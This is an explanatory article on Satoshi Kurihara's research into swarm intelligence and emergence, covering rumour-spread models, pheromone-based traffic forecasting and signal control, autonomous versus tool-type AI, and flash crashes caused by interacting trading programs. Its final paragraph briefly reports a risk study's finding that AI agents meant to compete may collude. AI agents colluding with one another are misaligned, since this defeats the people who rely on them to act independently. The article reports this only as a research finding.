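# Satoshi Kurihara's research on multi-agent systems, swarm intelligence and emergence

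## Who Kurihara is and the ideas his research uses

Satoshi Kurihara is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor at Keio University. He studies how order arises among many simple interacting parts, such as ants, traffic lights or people passing on messages, and draws on that work to argue that people can live alongside AI systems that choose their own actions. He received his doctorate from Keio in 2000 with a dissertation on how a machine can use planning and learning to choose its actions flexibly in complex surroundings that keep changing. The grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists him as an associate professor at Osaka University from 2007. He became a professor at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo in 2013 and, according to his Keio profile, moved to Keio in April 2018. Since April 2021 he has also headed a Keio research centre whose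 Japanese name combines the words for coexistence, intelligence, emergence and society.

Kurihara was the twentieth president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a learned society with about 6,000 members, from 28 June 2024 until 2026. He had earlier been its editor-in-chief for two years. He was still president on 25 May 2026, when JSAI announced its fortieth annual conference in a release that Washinmura carried as *Japan's Largest AI Academic Event* (2026). JSAI now lists him among its past presidents, and Yoichi Motomura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has succeeded him.

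### What ants do with scent

A colony of ants finding a short path to food illustrates most of the vocabulary in Kurihara's work. Each ant is an *agent*, a program, machine or living thing that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. The colony is a *multi-agent system*, several agents whose actions affect one another.

When there is no trail to follow, ants leave the nest and wander more or less at random until one finds food. On its way home, that ant lays a trail of scent, called a pheromone. Other ants that meet the trail tend to follow it to the food and add their own scent as they return.

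Suppose two routes connect the nest to the food. A round trip takes two minutes on one and four minutes on the other, and twenty ants are using each. Ten ants a minute return along the short route and only five along the long one, so the short route receives twice as much scent, although no ant has compared the two. Ants leaving the nest favour the stronger scent, so more of them take the short route and strengthen its scent further. Before long, nearly the whole colony is using it.

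The scent also evaporates, and the method depends on this. Suppose each returning ant adds one unit of scent and a tenth of the scent on the ground disappears every minute. The scent on each route then levels off when ants add it as fast as it evaporates, at 100 units on the short route and 50 on the long one. Once the ants abandon the long route, its scent halves about every six and a half minutes. The whole trail fades the same way when the food runs out, and the ants go back to wandering. Without evaporation, they would keep following the trail after the food was gone. Even with evaporation, a colony can get stuck on a long route if many ants have settled on it before a shorter one opens, because the old scent may be too strong for a faint new trail to compete.

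The short path is an example of *emergence*, in which a whole has a pattern or ability that none of its parts has or plans. *Swarm intelligence* is problem solving that emerges from many simple agents following local rules. Kurihara's (2022) conference abstract, *Swarm Intelligence as Key Stone of Next Generation Social Systems*, defines it as a mechanism in which order in the whole emerges as the sum of the local interactions of many simple agents. "Sum" is a little loose, since each ant's choice changes what the next ant meets, and this feedback turns a small difference between the routes into a large one. Kurihara favors the mechanism because it responds in real time and adapts, which suits problems that change while someone is trying to solve them. He gives two uses, controlling traffic signals without a central controller and simulating COVID-19 infections.

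Ants also show how agents can cooperate without communicating directly. Kurihara and three colleagues posed this problem in the title of a 2006 paper, "How can agent know the global information without close coordination?", listed in the computer science bibliography dblp. Ants solve it through *stigmergy*, indirect coordination through marks that agents leave in their shared surroundings. An ant doesn't need a map or a count of the other ants, because the scent on the ground records where they have been. In software, the scent becomes a *digital pheromone*, a stored number that agents raise, pass on and let decay. Kurihara's method for forecasting traffic jams uses such numbers.

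### How a false rumour spreads

On a social network, the surroundings are the links between users. A *complex network* is a large web of links, such as who follows whom online, whose structure affects what spreads through it. The earthquake and tsunami that struck eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 prompted Kurihara's clearest work on such networks. People used Twitter to find out about shelter and rescue, and false rumours spread through the same links.

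Okada, Sakaki and colleagues (2013), in *False Rumor Diffusion Analysis based on The SIR-Extended Information Diffusion Model*, a conference paper with Kurihara as its last author, started from a standard model of epidemics. The SIR model, which goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). Susceptible people catch the disease at a rate proportional to their contacts with infected ones, and infected people recover at a steady rate:

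dS/dt = −p·I·S

dI/dt = p·I·S − r·I

dR/dt = r·I

Here p is the infection rate and r the recovery rate. A rumour differs from a disease in ways that affect the equations. In the model, people recover from a false belief only when they see a correction, not simply as time passes. The correction also spreads from person to person. Many people read a rumour without repeating it, and when the correction arrives, they may behave differently from someone who has never heard the rumour.

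Okada and colleagues therefore used five states. A user has seen neither message (S), has seen the rumour and kept quiet (call this V), has posted the rumour (I), has seen the correction and kept quiet (W), or has posted the correction (R). No one who has seen the correction goes back to the rumour. If N is the number of users and F the average number of followers, and if every follower sees every post, then the number of people who have posted the rumour changes as

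dI/dt = (F/N)·I·(p·S + q·V) − (F/N)·R·I

The first term covers people who see the rumour and pass it on, with probability p if it is new to them and q if they had seen it before and stayed silent. The second removes people who had posted the rumour and now see the correction. Some of them post the correction, and the rest fall silent.

Their data were tweets from around the time of the earthquake and a record of who followed whom on 30 January 2011, about six weeks before it. They chose seven rumours and sorted the tweets about each by keyword. One rumour was that an explosion at a Cosmo Oil site had released toxic substances that would fall with the rain. They searched for words such as "umbrella" and "raincoat" to find tweets spreading it, and words such as "lie" and "harmless" to find tweets correcting it. Other rumours were that Turkey had given Japan ten billion yen, that the Japanese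 government had refused donations from Taiwan, that the creator of Pokémon had died in the tsunami, and that money given to Fuji Television would go to the Japan Committee for UNICEF.

These five rumours each spread in a single burst, while the other two kept returning. One of the recurring rumours was that kelp or gargling liquid, which both contain iodine, would protect against radioactive iodine. The other was that people in other regions should save electricity so that power could go to the area around Tokyo. Okada and colleagues noticed that the single-burst rumours concerned events, such as an explosion, a gift or a death, while people needed specialist knowledge to recognise the recurring ones as false. They also distinguished rumours that spread at the same time as their corrections from those that spread at a different time.

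They then simulated the five single-burst rumours on an artificial network of 50,000 users, in which most users had few links and a few had very many. Each simulated user could post the rumour at most once and the correction at most once. For each rumour they set the following probabilities from the data.

| Rumour | Passes on the rumour when first seeing it | Posts the correction, not having posted the rumour | Posts the correction, having posted the rumour |
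|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmo Oil | 5% | 10% | 14.7% |
| Turkey's gift | 5% | 3.75% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan's donations | 6% | 0.72% | 2.6% |
| Pokémon creator | 21% | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| Fuji Television | 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The shape of the network affects how far a rumour spreads. If 5% of the people who see a rumour repeat it, a user with a thousand followers prompts fifty repeats on average. A user with ten followers prompts only half a repeat, so a chain running through such users soon ends.

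Okada and colleagues report that the simulated curves reproduced the way the real rumours had spread. In their table, the chance of passing on the rumour was nearly the same in four of the five cases, at 5 or 6%. Among people who had not posted the rumour, the chance of passing on the correction ran from under 1% to almost 36%, a fifty-fold range. If those figures are roughly right, the rumours differed much more in how readily people passed on the correction than in how readily they passed on the rumour itself, so getting people to pass on corrections would be the thing to work on in the next disaster.

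Okada and colleagues fitted the probabilities to each rumour separately and compared the simulated curves with the real ones without a numerical measure of fit. The model can therefore be fitted to a past rumour, which is much easier than predicting the course of a new one. The comparison also does not test the role of silent readers, the most original part of the model. Twitter data do not show who merely read a tweet, so in the simulation, users who first kept quiet never posted about the same message later (q = 0), and silent readers of the rumour were exactly as likely to post the correction as people who had heard nothing. Okada and colleagues left the two recurring rumours, including the one about iodine, for later work.

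The journal version, *SIR-Extended Information Diffusion Model of False Rumor and its Prevention Strategy* (Okada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2014), also discusses how to stop such rumours. The group then moved from equations for whole populations, which treat every user as average, to simulations of individual agents. Its 2016 model gave each simulated Twitter user a character and a daily routine, and let information arrive by several paths. Keio University's list of papers includes a 2018 article by Ikeda, Sakaki, Toriumi and Kurihara that tests methods for holding rumours back.

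### Order from below and control from above

The ant trail and the rumour are both *bottom-up* patterns, which form as each agent follows its own local rule. In a *top-down* design, someone chooses the pattern first and directs the parts to produce it. Bottom-up systems adapt quickly but are hard to direct toward a particular result, and much of Kurihara's funded research has been about combining quick adaptation with control. One of his grants, from 2008 to 2010, was for a "top-down controllable" way of coordinating agents.

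The next project, *Proposal of adaptive coordination formation control mechanism for multiagent planning*, ran from April 2011 to March 2014, with a budget of 9.23 million yen and Toshiharu Sugawara of Waseda University as co-investigator. Its entry in KAKEN, the national database of research grants, lists three ways of organising agents: a central controller can direct them, they can coordinate directly with one another, or they can coordinate indirectly, as ants do. Kurihara and Sugawara looked for a way to change between such arrangements as conditions change, using traffic lights as their main test case. The lights coordinated indirectly to react to shifting traffic, and directly to form a "green wave", in which several lights turn green one after another so that cars can pass without stopping. The researchers compared this combination with other methods in simulation.

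Over the same years, Kurihara held a smaller, more exploratory kind of grant to study how hierarchies emerge in large complex systems, or how levels of organisation could form without a designer. With a follow-up grant from 2014 to 2016, he applied the idea of many emergent layers to the information systems that a society depends on.

He has also worked with biologists on ants. Ants tell nestmates from strangers by a blend of waxy substances on the body surface. The blend differs from colony to colony, and ants detect it with tiny sensory hairs on their antennae. In 2018 Yusuke Takeichi and eighteen co-authors, including Kurihara, published a study of one such hair in the Japanese carpenter ant. They imaged 352 cross sections with an electron microscope, rebuilt the hair in three dimensions, and used a mathematical simulation to examine what they call a "putative" neural network inside it,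 meaning that the network is a hypothesis about how the hair works. The study extends Kurihara's interest in interactions between ants to interactions inside a single sense organ. Kurihara, Takeichi and two others later published a method for identifying structures in such microscope images when people have labelled only a few of them by hand.

Kurihara intends this work to lead to a new kind of AI. In a research summary on a Keio University page, he writes that the next generation of AI will be larger, more complex and more dynamic, and that building it will take some coordination of bottom-up and top-down approaches. He imagines a "networking mechanism of networks" and calls the result a "Cognitive Reactor" or "Neural Reactor". He hopes to build such a system, but the summary does not include a design.

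The social purpose is clearer. The home page of the centre he directs, Keio University's *人とAIとの共生社会実現を目指して* (roughly, "towards a society in which people and AI coexist"), calls for a move from AI as a tool to AI that takes the initiative and lives with people, as a workmate in an ageing country and as a trusted everyday partner. It uses the concept of emergence to argue for putting individuals first, describing society as an insubstantial idea that emerges from what individual people do, and saying that too much attention to it can hide the people themselves. On another Keio University page, Kurihara states his aim as a general-purpose, autonomous AI that can coexist with people. He writes that people must feel close to it and secure with it, and that the AI should pay attention to them and actively engage with them.

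## Forecasting traffic jams and estimating missing traffic data

Kurihara and his students have worked on road traffic since at least 2008. Two of their systems use digital pheromones, one to forecast jams a few minutes ahead and the other to estimate traffic on roads without sensors. They have also designed traffic lights that set their own timing, which are the part of this work that has been used on real roads.

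### Forecasting a jam

Drivers in Japan could already get congestion reports from two services, one using road sensors and the other using "probe cars", which report their own position and speed. Both services collected their data on a central server and updated their reports every five minutes. Kurihara (2013), in *Traffic-Congestion Forecasting Algorithm Based on Pheromone Communication Model*, argued that five-minute updates were too slow for traffic that changes from minute to minute, and that a server failure could cause serious problems. He proposed putting a small computer at every intersection instead. Each one runs an agent that counts the cars entering and leaving a stretch of road and exchanges digital pheromones with neighbouring agents once a minute.

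Ando and colleagues published a pheromone model of congestion in 2006 in which cars played the role of insects. According to Kurihara, the model required every car to carry the same probe equipment, but each carmaker was developing its own. He made the roads the agents so that his method would work with whatever equipment the cars carried.

An agent first works out how full its road is:

density = (number of cars × length of a car) / (length of the road × number of lanes)

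The "length of a car" includes the gap to the car in front. If that length is 8 metres, a 400-metre single-lane road holds 50 cars, so 20 cars give it a density of 0.4.

Cars move forward along the road, but a jam grows backward, because the queue lengthens at its tail. The forecast has a term for each of these movements, plus a factor for the trend on the road itself:

τ(x) = e·τ(x−1) + Δτ(x) + q(x)

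Here τ(x) is the density that the agent forecasts x minutes from now, and τ(0) is the density it has just measured.

Δτ is the traffic arriving from the roads behind. The agent takes the number of cars that each of those roads gained or lost in the last minute, and counts only the part that could reach the next road within a minute. This part depends on the speed limit, the share of time the light is green and how full the road is. Once a road is half full, the model slows its traffic in proportion to the density. The agent then assumes that 70% of the counted traffic goes straight on, 20% turns left and 10% turns right.

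The term q represents the queue growing back from the roads ahead. It is their density minus that of the agent's own road, with the same 70, 20 and 10% weights. If the roads ahead are denser, q raises the forecast.

Kurihara calls e the evaporation rate. It is 0.9 when the road is losing cars unusually fast compared with a previous day, 1.1 when it is gaining them unusually fast, and 1 otherwise. At 1.1 the pheromone grows, whereas a real ant's pheromone grows only when another ant adds to it.

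Kurihara starts τ as a density and Δτ as a count of cars, so the two can't be added directly. This example therefore divides the count by 50, the number of cars that fill the road. Suppose the road has a density of 0.4 and an ordinary trend, so e is 1. The road directly behind it gained ten cars in the last minute, or 0.2 in density, and three-quarters of that change can travel the length of the road in a minute. Then Δτ is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.105. The road straight ahead has a density of 0.6 and the side roads have the same density as the agent's own road, so q is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The forecast for one minute ahead is 0.4 + 0.105 + 0.14 = 0.645, or about 32 cars. If the count were left undivided, the forecast would be 5.79, nearly six times the road's capacity.

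To forecast two minutes ahead, the agents repeat the calculation using one another's one-minute forecasts. With each repetition, information about a jam spreads one road further, so a five-minute forecast can reflect conditions five roads away even though agents communicate only with their neighbours.

Kurihara tested the method in a simulation of a 5×5 grid of single-lane roads, with neighbouring intersections 400 metres apart and a traffic light between them. In one test, he varied the amount of traffic so that jams formed and cleared over about two hours. In the other, he imitated accidents by abruptly changing the traffic density on one road. He scored each forecast by its correlation with the congestion that followed, where 1 is a perfect match.

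| Cause of the jam | Method | 1 minute ahead | 3 minutes ahead | 5 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing traffic | Pheromones | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changing traffic | Conventional | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Sudden accident | Pheromones | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Sudden accident | Conventional | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The accident figures look like a very large improvement, but the conventional method is a weak basis for comparison. It assumes that present congestion will generally continue for the next few minutes, so its forecasts are bound to lag after an accident. Kurihara chose it because he thought it roughly equivalent to what the two Japanese services offered at five minutes. It therefore fairly represents what drivers had, but comparing against it is a poor test of whether the pheromone method forecasts better than other methods that use live counts from nearby roads.

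Correlation also measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together, so a forecast that was always double the true density would still score 1. The results do support the narrower claim that agents exchanging a few numbers with their neighbours can detect a coming jam, at least on a small, regular grid. Kurihara planned to repeat the evaluation with detailed maps and traffic data from the whole of Japan.

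### Filling in for missing sensors

The forecasting method needs a sensor at every intersection. Ogawa, Tsuboi and Kurihara pointed out in *Proposal of traffic control system by Swarm intelligence mechanism* that real road networks have far fewer, which makes it hard to use any signal control that relies on plentiful traffic counts. In *Traffic information interpolation method based on traffic flow emergence using swarm intelligence* (2023), Suga, Fujimori and colleagues, with Kurihara as last author, tried to estimate the missing counts from existing sensors.

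Their software agents are much closer to real ants. They walk over a map on which each point is a stretch of road, and a line joins two points if a car can drive from one to the other. The scent they leave on the lines builds up into trails between roads that carry similar amounts of traffic. If a trail joins two sensors with nearly equal counts, the roads along it probably carry about that much traffic.

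Each road with a sensor sends out as many agents as its average number of cars per signal cycle (one full sequence of the lights) over the last five cycles. A road that averages 30 cars per cycle sends out 30 agents, each carrying the number 30. Busy roads get more agents and so more scent. Suga and colleagues intended this because they cared most about the main flows.

At each junction, an agent chooses a direction with a probability proportional to its scent. If the scent is 6 straight ahead, 3 to the left and 1 to the right, the agent goes straight on 60% of the time. Agents also occasionally choose at random, so that they keep finding new routes. Every line starts with a scent of 0.1.

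The walk ends when the agent reaches another road with a sensor. It compares the count there with the number it is carrying, and on its way back it adds this much scent to every line along its route:

deposit = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the difference between the two counts. If both are 30, the deposit is 1. If the second is 26, the deposit falls to 1/5. After each round 5% of all scent evaporates, so a trail that agents stop using loses half its strength in about 14 rounds. The program runs repeated rounds in every signal cycle and carries the scent over to the next.

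On the way out, the agent also offers its number as an estimate to each road it passes that has no sensor. The offer comes with a reliability score:

reliability = 0.95^h × average scent per line so far

where h is the number of steps from the agent's starting road. An offer from two steps away along a trail with an average scent of 10 scores about 9.0. One from six steps away scores about 8.8, even if its trail has a scent of 12. The road takes the offer with the highest score, so in this basic version each estimate is a recent count copied from one other road.

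Copying fails where two flows merge. Suppose two roads carrying 30 cars each join into one that carries 60. An agent from either road finds a difference of 30 and deposits only 1/31, so no trail forms even though the traffic does go this way. Suga and colleagues corrected the comparison by using the routes the agents had taken. If half the agents on the merged road came by the same route as a given agent, half of the 60 cars probably did too. That agent then compares 30 with 30, finds no difference and deposits 1.

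The program applies the same reasoning in reverse to estimate the traffic after a merge. If an agent carries 30 and its route accounts for half of the offers, the program estimates 60. The flows don't have to be equal, since busier roads send out more agents. But agents choose their routes partly by chance, so the shares would be unreliable with few agents, and this version sends out five times as many.

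In a simulated merge, the correction reduced the average error on the road after the junction from 9.02 cars per cycle to 6.03. Across all the roads Suga and colleagues scored, the error fell only from 5.40 to 4.96, because the correction makes little difference elsewhere. These are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

In their other tests, they compared the basic method with three simpler ones. The first used hourly counts from a traffic survey like the one Japan carries out every five years. The second, clustering, grouped roads with similar survey counts, then averaged the live counts from the sensors in a road's group. The third, the neighbour method, copied the count from the busiest road that had a sensor and was within two steps. Halfway through most of the tests, the main traffic flow switched to a different route.

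| Simulated test | Survey | Clustering | Neighbour | Ants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main route constant | 3.91 | 3.39 | 2.84 | 2.88 |
| Before the switch | 4.23 | 3.60 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| After the switch | 8.77 | 8.54 | 3.30 | 3.40 |
| Few sensors, before the switch | 4.36 | 3.79 | 8.18 | 3.21 |
| Few sensors, after the switch | 7.88 | 7.40 | 7.16 | 3.91 |
| Real road map, before the switch | 2.93 | 3.20 | not tested | 3.29 |
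| Real road map, after the switch | 8.56 | 7.42 | not tested | 3.59 |

The two methods that depend on a survey predictably fail when the traffic changes route. The neighbour method is simple, and with enough sensors it did very slightly better than the ants in every test. The ants were clearly better only when a long section of the main road had no sensors. The neighbour method then had no main-road sensor within its two steps, while the ants' trails still connected the two ends of the gap. Using sensors further along the road might have narrowed the difference, but Suga and colleagues did not try this. They also left the neighbour method out of the test on the real map.

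That last test simulated twelve hours of traffic on the layout of real roads. The survey did best before the switch, but it had the advantage of coming from a simulation of the same normal traffic, whereas a real survey could be years out of date.

All the scores are for roads on the main streams, which the method was built to favour. On the artificial map, six cars followed the main stream for every one that chose its own way, so the ants had a strong pattern to find. It is unknown how well the method would estimate traffic on quieter side streets, which matters because a traffic light has to divide its green time between those streets and the main road. The method also has trouble with roads beyond the last sensor. In one test, no trail formed at the very start of the main stream because the first sensor was one road further on.

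### Traffic lights on real roads

Better traffic counts are useful mainly because they allow better signals. Most Japanese traffic lights repeat fixed patterns or receive one of several prepared patterns from a control centre, and Kurihara's group has tried to let each light set its own timing. Satoh, Nagaoka and colleagues (2008), including researchers from the manufacturer Sumitomo Electric, proposed such a system in *Construction of Autonomous Traffic Light Control System using Multi-Agent Model*. Konaka, Yano and colleagues (2010), also working with Sumitomo Electric, addressed the "split", the way a light divides its cycle between the directions of traffic, in *Construction of Traffic Light System dispersing split value using Spring Model*.

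Ten years later the group added the "offset", the delay between one light turning green and the next. Fujimori, Ohno and colleagues (2020) described two methods in *Distributed Traffic Lights Control based on Swarm Intelligence*. In the first, each light sets its split and offset with a spring model, using its own and its neighbours' traffic data. In the second, neighbouring lights form groups that coordinate their offsets over a wider area. This second method continues Kurihara's earlier interest in combining local reactions with larger-scale order.

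Other researchers have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error when to switch the traffic lights. Suga and colleagues acknowledge that it performs very well but point out that it can change the lights in quick succession, and that engineers would have to restrict it for safety.

The group has since tested its own signal control method on public roads. In *Experiments and Evaluation of an Adaptive Traffic Light Control Method*, Nakamura, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) used live traffic data to control the split and offset of the lights. They found the method effective "to a certain extent" at first, but it failed in some cases, for reasons that included the number of vehicles passing through. They then let it control the cycle length as well, adjusted its settings and repeated the experiment. This is a modest result, but the method was tested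 with real drivers, unlike the jam forecasts and missing-sensor estimates in the published tests.

This experiment was probably part of a larger national project. *Establishing a Lightweight Traffic Control System* (2022), a news item from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), describes a trial that began on 24 March 2022 at 12 intersections in Shizuoka Prefecture. NEDO, a Japanese public agency that funds industrial research, ran it with the UTMS Society, a traffic-management body, and the cooperation of the police. The engineers added AI units to conventional signal controllers to keep the safety of the older equipment. The lights exchanged information and adjusted their timing to match. The organisers expected average travel times to fall by 15–20%.

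The news item doesn't mention Keio or Kurihara, but NEDO's *「人工知能技術適用によるスマート社会の実現」終了時評価報告書* (2024), the final evaluation of the programme that funded the trial, lists Keio among nine contractors for the work on traffic signals, along with Sumitomo Electric and the UTMS Society. It puts the cost of that work at 508 million yen from 2020 to 2022. The same programme funded Suga and colleagues, who were planning to combine their estimates with self-timing signals on real roads. The outside reviewers wrote that the signal work had exceeded its targets, and one specifically praised the involvement of the police. However, meeting a project's targets is weaker evidence than a measured change in travel time, and with nine contractors involved, it is unclear how much credit Kurihara's methods deserve.

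### What drivers want and what the network needs

Kurihara starts his 2013 chapter with a problem that even perfect traffic forecasts and counts would not solve. In most multi-agent systems, he writes, the agents all work towards the system's goal. On the road, each driver's goal of finding the quickest route competes with the system's goals of clearing jams and keeping the average journey short.

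For example, suppose 100 drivers can take either a ring road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a road through town, which takes one minute for every five cars on it. As long as anyone is on the ring road, the town road is quicker, so drivers keep switching until all 100 are in town and everyone's journey takes 20 minutes. If 50 of them stayed on the ring road, the other 50 would take only ten minutes and the average would fall to 15, but each driver on the ring road could still save time by switching to the town road.

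The drivers in this example know exactly how long each road will take, so a better forecast would not help them. Someone would have to keep half of them out of town, or give them a reason to stay out. Kurihara likewise concludes that, in traffic generally, it may be necessary to restrict what each agent does so that the system can reach its goals.

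## Autonomous AI and the unexpected behaviour of groups

Kurihara's traffic agents follow rules that he and his students wrote. He discussed machines with more freedom in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (roughly, "the truth about the AI threat, and coexistence between people and AI"), an article in volume 4, number 2 of the Japanese communications ministry's policy journal. He uses *tool-type AI* for systems that act only when and how a person tells them to, and *autonomous AI* for systems that pursue a goal set by their designer but choose their own sub-goals and actions. Kurihara hopes autonomous AI will live alongside people, but he argues that even tool-type AI can get out of control when many programs interact.

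### Automatic and autonomous

Kurihara notes that people talk about automatic washing machines but never about autonomous ones. The manufacturer of an automatic machine holds the goal and builds in only the behaviour that serves it. An autonomous machine holds the goal itself and must choose actions that suit the situation.

He then adds learning as a second requirement. An insect has the goal of staying alive, but it chooses among inborn routines using inborn rules, so Kurihara places it very close to automatic. People have the same goal, but they can also change how they react and add to what they can do. He would reserve "autonomous" for systems that try out and acquire new behaviour in pursuit of a goal. The Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot dog AIBO don't meet this requirement, even though they seem to have a will of their own.

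The line between automatic and autonomous systems is less sharp than it sounds. Kurihara gave a talk under the same title in November 2020, and in his slides, *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* (2020), he concedes that an automatic system has a simple built-in goal, while an autonomous one has a "meta" goal and finds its own data and methods. The difference is then how general the goal is and how much the machine works out for itself. The test also classes ants as automatic, but an ant colony can find a path that no ant knew, so a group can evidently be much more flexible than its members.

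Kurihara wants to use this flexibility inside a single machine. He argues that AI trained on data copes badly when its surroundings change, because what it has learned is always limited. It also needs to respond on the spot, from the bottom up, and he looks to emergent methods for that. He expects AI that combines learned knowledge with improvised responses to be highly general. He calls autonomy a different technology from machine learning and says Japan has not fallen behind the United States and China in it.

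### A network that chooses actions

Kurihara had worked on a similar combination for decades. dblp lists papers he published in 1997 and 1998 on switching between "reactive" planning (reacting at once) and "deliberate" planning (thinking ahead). Shimokawa, Yoshida and two colleagues, including Kurihara, presented a newer version, which they call an "agent activation spreading network", as a step towards artificial general intelligence in *Automatic Parameter Tuning Based on Agent Similarity in Activity Propagation Multi-Agent Planning* (2022). The same four researchers published a journal article on it in 2023.

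The agents in this network are small parts of one machine's control program. Each does one simple thing, such as sensing an enemy or moving down, and together they determine what the machine does next. The design builds on an earlier one by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, in which every agent has three lists: the conditions it needs before it can act, what its action makes true, and what its action makes false.

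These lists link the agents, and a quantity called activation flows along the links. Some of it comes from the present situation and goes to agents whose conditions are already met, which produces quick reactions. Some comes from the goal and goes to an agent that could achieve it, then back to agents that could make that action possible, which amounts to planning. Agents with conflicting actions lower each other's activation. When an agent's activation passes its threshold, the agent acts and its activation returns to zero.

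In the 2023 version, agents send activation using a mixture of two formulas:

steady signal = I × min(x, 1)

urgent signal = I / (x² + 1)

Here x is a reading, such as the distance to an enemy, and I is the agent's intensity. Suppose the intensity is 20, the receiving agent's threshold is 50, and the agent that senses enemies uses only the urgent formula. An enemy at distance 3 produces 2 units of activation per step, so the "Avoid Enemy" agent takes 26 steps to pass its threshold. At distance 1, the signal is 10 units and the agent takes six steps. "Avoid Enemy" then activates a movement agent, such as "Down" if the enemy is above. The steady formula suits less urgent conditions, such as whether the machine is carrying something. If x is 1 whenever it is, the signal stays at 20 until the machine puts the object down.

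Each agent therefore has three settings: its threshold, its intensity and its mixture of the two formulas. Setting them all by hand is impractical in a large network, so Shimokawa and colleagues evolved them. Their program starts with random settings, lets each set control a player in a simple game, and builds the next generation from the sets that score best. They compared four ways of doing this. A genetic algorithm combines the settings of two good players and changes a few at random. Differential evolution changes settings by the differences between other players' settings, and particle swarm optimisation moves each set towards the best ones found so far. NEAT evolves a small neural network that takes the words in an agent's name and outputs its settings, so agents with similar names, such as "Go to Tile" and "Go to Base", get related values.

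The game was "tile world", a grid on which the player collects tiles and takes them to holes, avoids an enemy that drains its energy, and recharges at a base. A tile scored one point and a hole scored two. Shimokawa and colleagues tried each of the four methods with every choice of settings to evolve, 28 combinations in all. NEAT did best, followed by the genetic algorithm, differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation. Evolving the thresholds and the mixture while leaving the intensity fixed worked best.

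The most interesting result was that evolution adapted the enemy sensor to the rules of the game, although nobody had told the program which agents should react quickly. When the enemy drained more energy, the sensor moved towards the urgent formula. When the base supplied more energy, so that an attack mattered less, it moved back towards the steady one. The tile sensor hardly changed in either case.

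The case for NEAT is weaker. In one test, the researchers added money to the game, along with three new agents to sense, approach and collect it. NEAT's trained network supplied settings for the new agents, while the other methods gave them random ones, so the NEAT player unsurprisingly collected the most. The researchers also credit NEAT and the genetic algorithm with "mutation", which they say the other two methods lack, but their description of differential evolution includes a mutation step. In an earlier paper, *Proposition of Agent behavior selection framework in dynamic and complex environments*, Shimokawa, Yoshida and Kurihara favoured differential evolution, so the ranking may depend on the details of the set-up.

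By Kurihara's test, the player is closer to an insect than to a person. It switches well between its routines, but it collects money only because people wrote three agents for that task. The researchers say that a real environment would need far too many agents to write by hand, and they left the automatic creation of agents for later. They also suggest using knowledge from large AI models as agents. They did not compare their network with a player trained by deep learning, so the experiments do not show whether the combination Kurihara recommends beats learning alone.

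### Flash crashes

Kurihara does not think that tool-type AI, which does only what it is programmed to do, is safer than a machine that chooses its own actions. His example is a flash crash, a sudden plunge in market prices, in which every trading program works exactly as its engineers intended. In the market he imagines, nearly all the programs sell heavily if prices drop fast enough, and a few also sell when words such as "disaster" or "terrorism" flood Twitter. When such words do flood Twitter, those few programs sell. The fall in price prompts several others to sell, and the further fall prompts nearly all the rest.

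A small example shows why checking the programs one by one would not help. Ten programs each hold a share priced at 100 yen, and every sale lowers the price by one yen. The first program sells on bad news, the second sells once the price has fallen by one yen, the third once it has fallen by two, and so on up to the tenth. Bad news then makes all ten sell, and the price drops to 90. If the fourth program waits for a fall of four yen instead of three, the selling stops after three sales, because the price is 97 and no other program has reached its limit. This small change prevents most of the crash, but the program's owner could not know that without seeing the other nine, and Kurihara points out that trading firms keep their programs secret.

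The best-known real case happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. According to their report's summary, reproduced by TraderPlanet, the major share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

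The regulators traced the crash to one very large sale. An investor wanted to offset the risk in its shares by selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with the 9% rule sells 900 in the next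 minute. If fast traders push the volume to 40,000 by trading with one another, the program sells 3,600, although there are hardly any new buyers. Other traders, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

This differs from Kurihara's account of many programs overreacting to the same signal. *The Flash Crash*, a study that used detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. That finding is evidence against Kurihara's claim that fast trading itself is the main factor in such crashes. But it supports his more general argument, because behaviour that had been harmless for three days became part of a crash once the market around it changed.

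Some parts may not have been sound. A program that sells contracts worth over $4 billion regardless of price seems dangerous on its own, and a price limit might have prevented the worst of the crash. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), which had its own record to defend, replied that the sale was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the big sale began. The crash is therefore good evidence that market conditions can make ordinary trading dangerous, but weaker evidence that a market of well-designed programs would collapse.

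In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude, broadly as Kurihara does, that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. Besides cascades, they describe how agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. Agents that learn also change their behaviour in response to one another, so even someone who knew all their current rules could not rely on those rules later.

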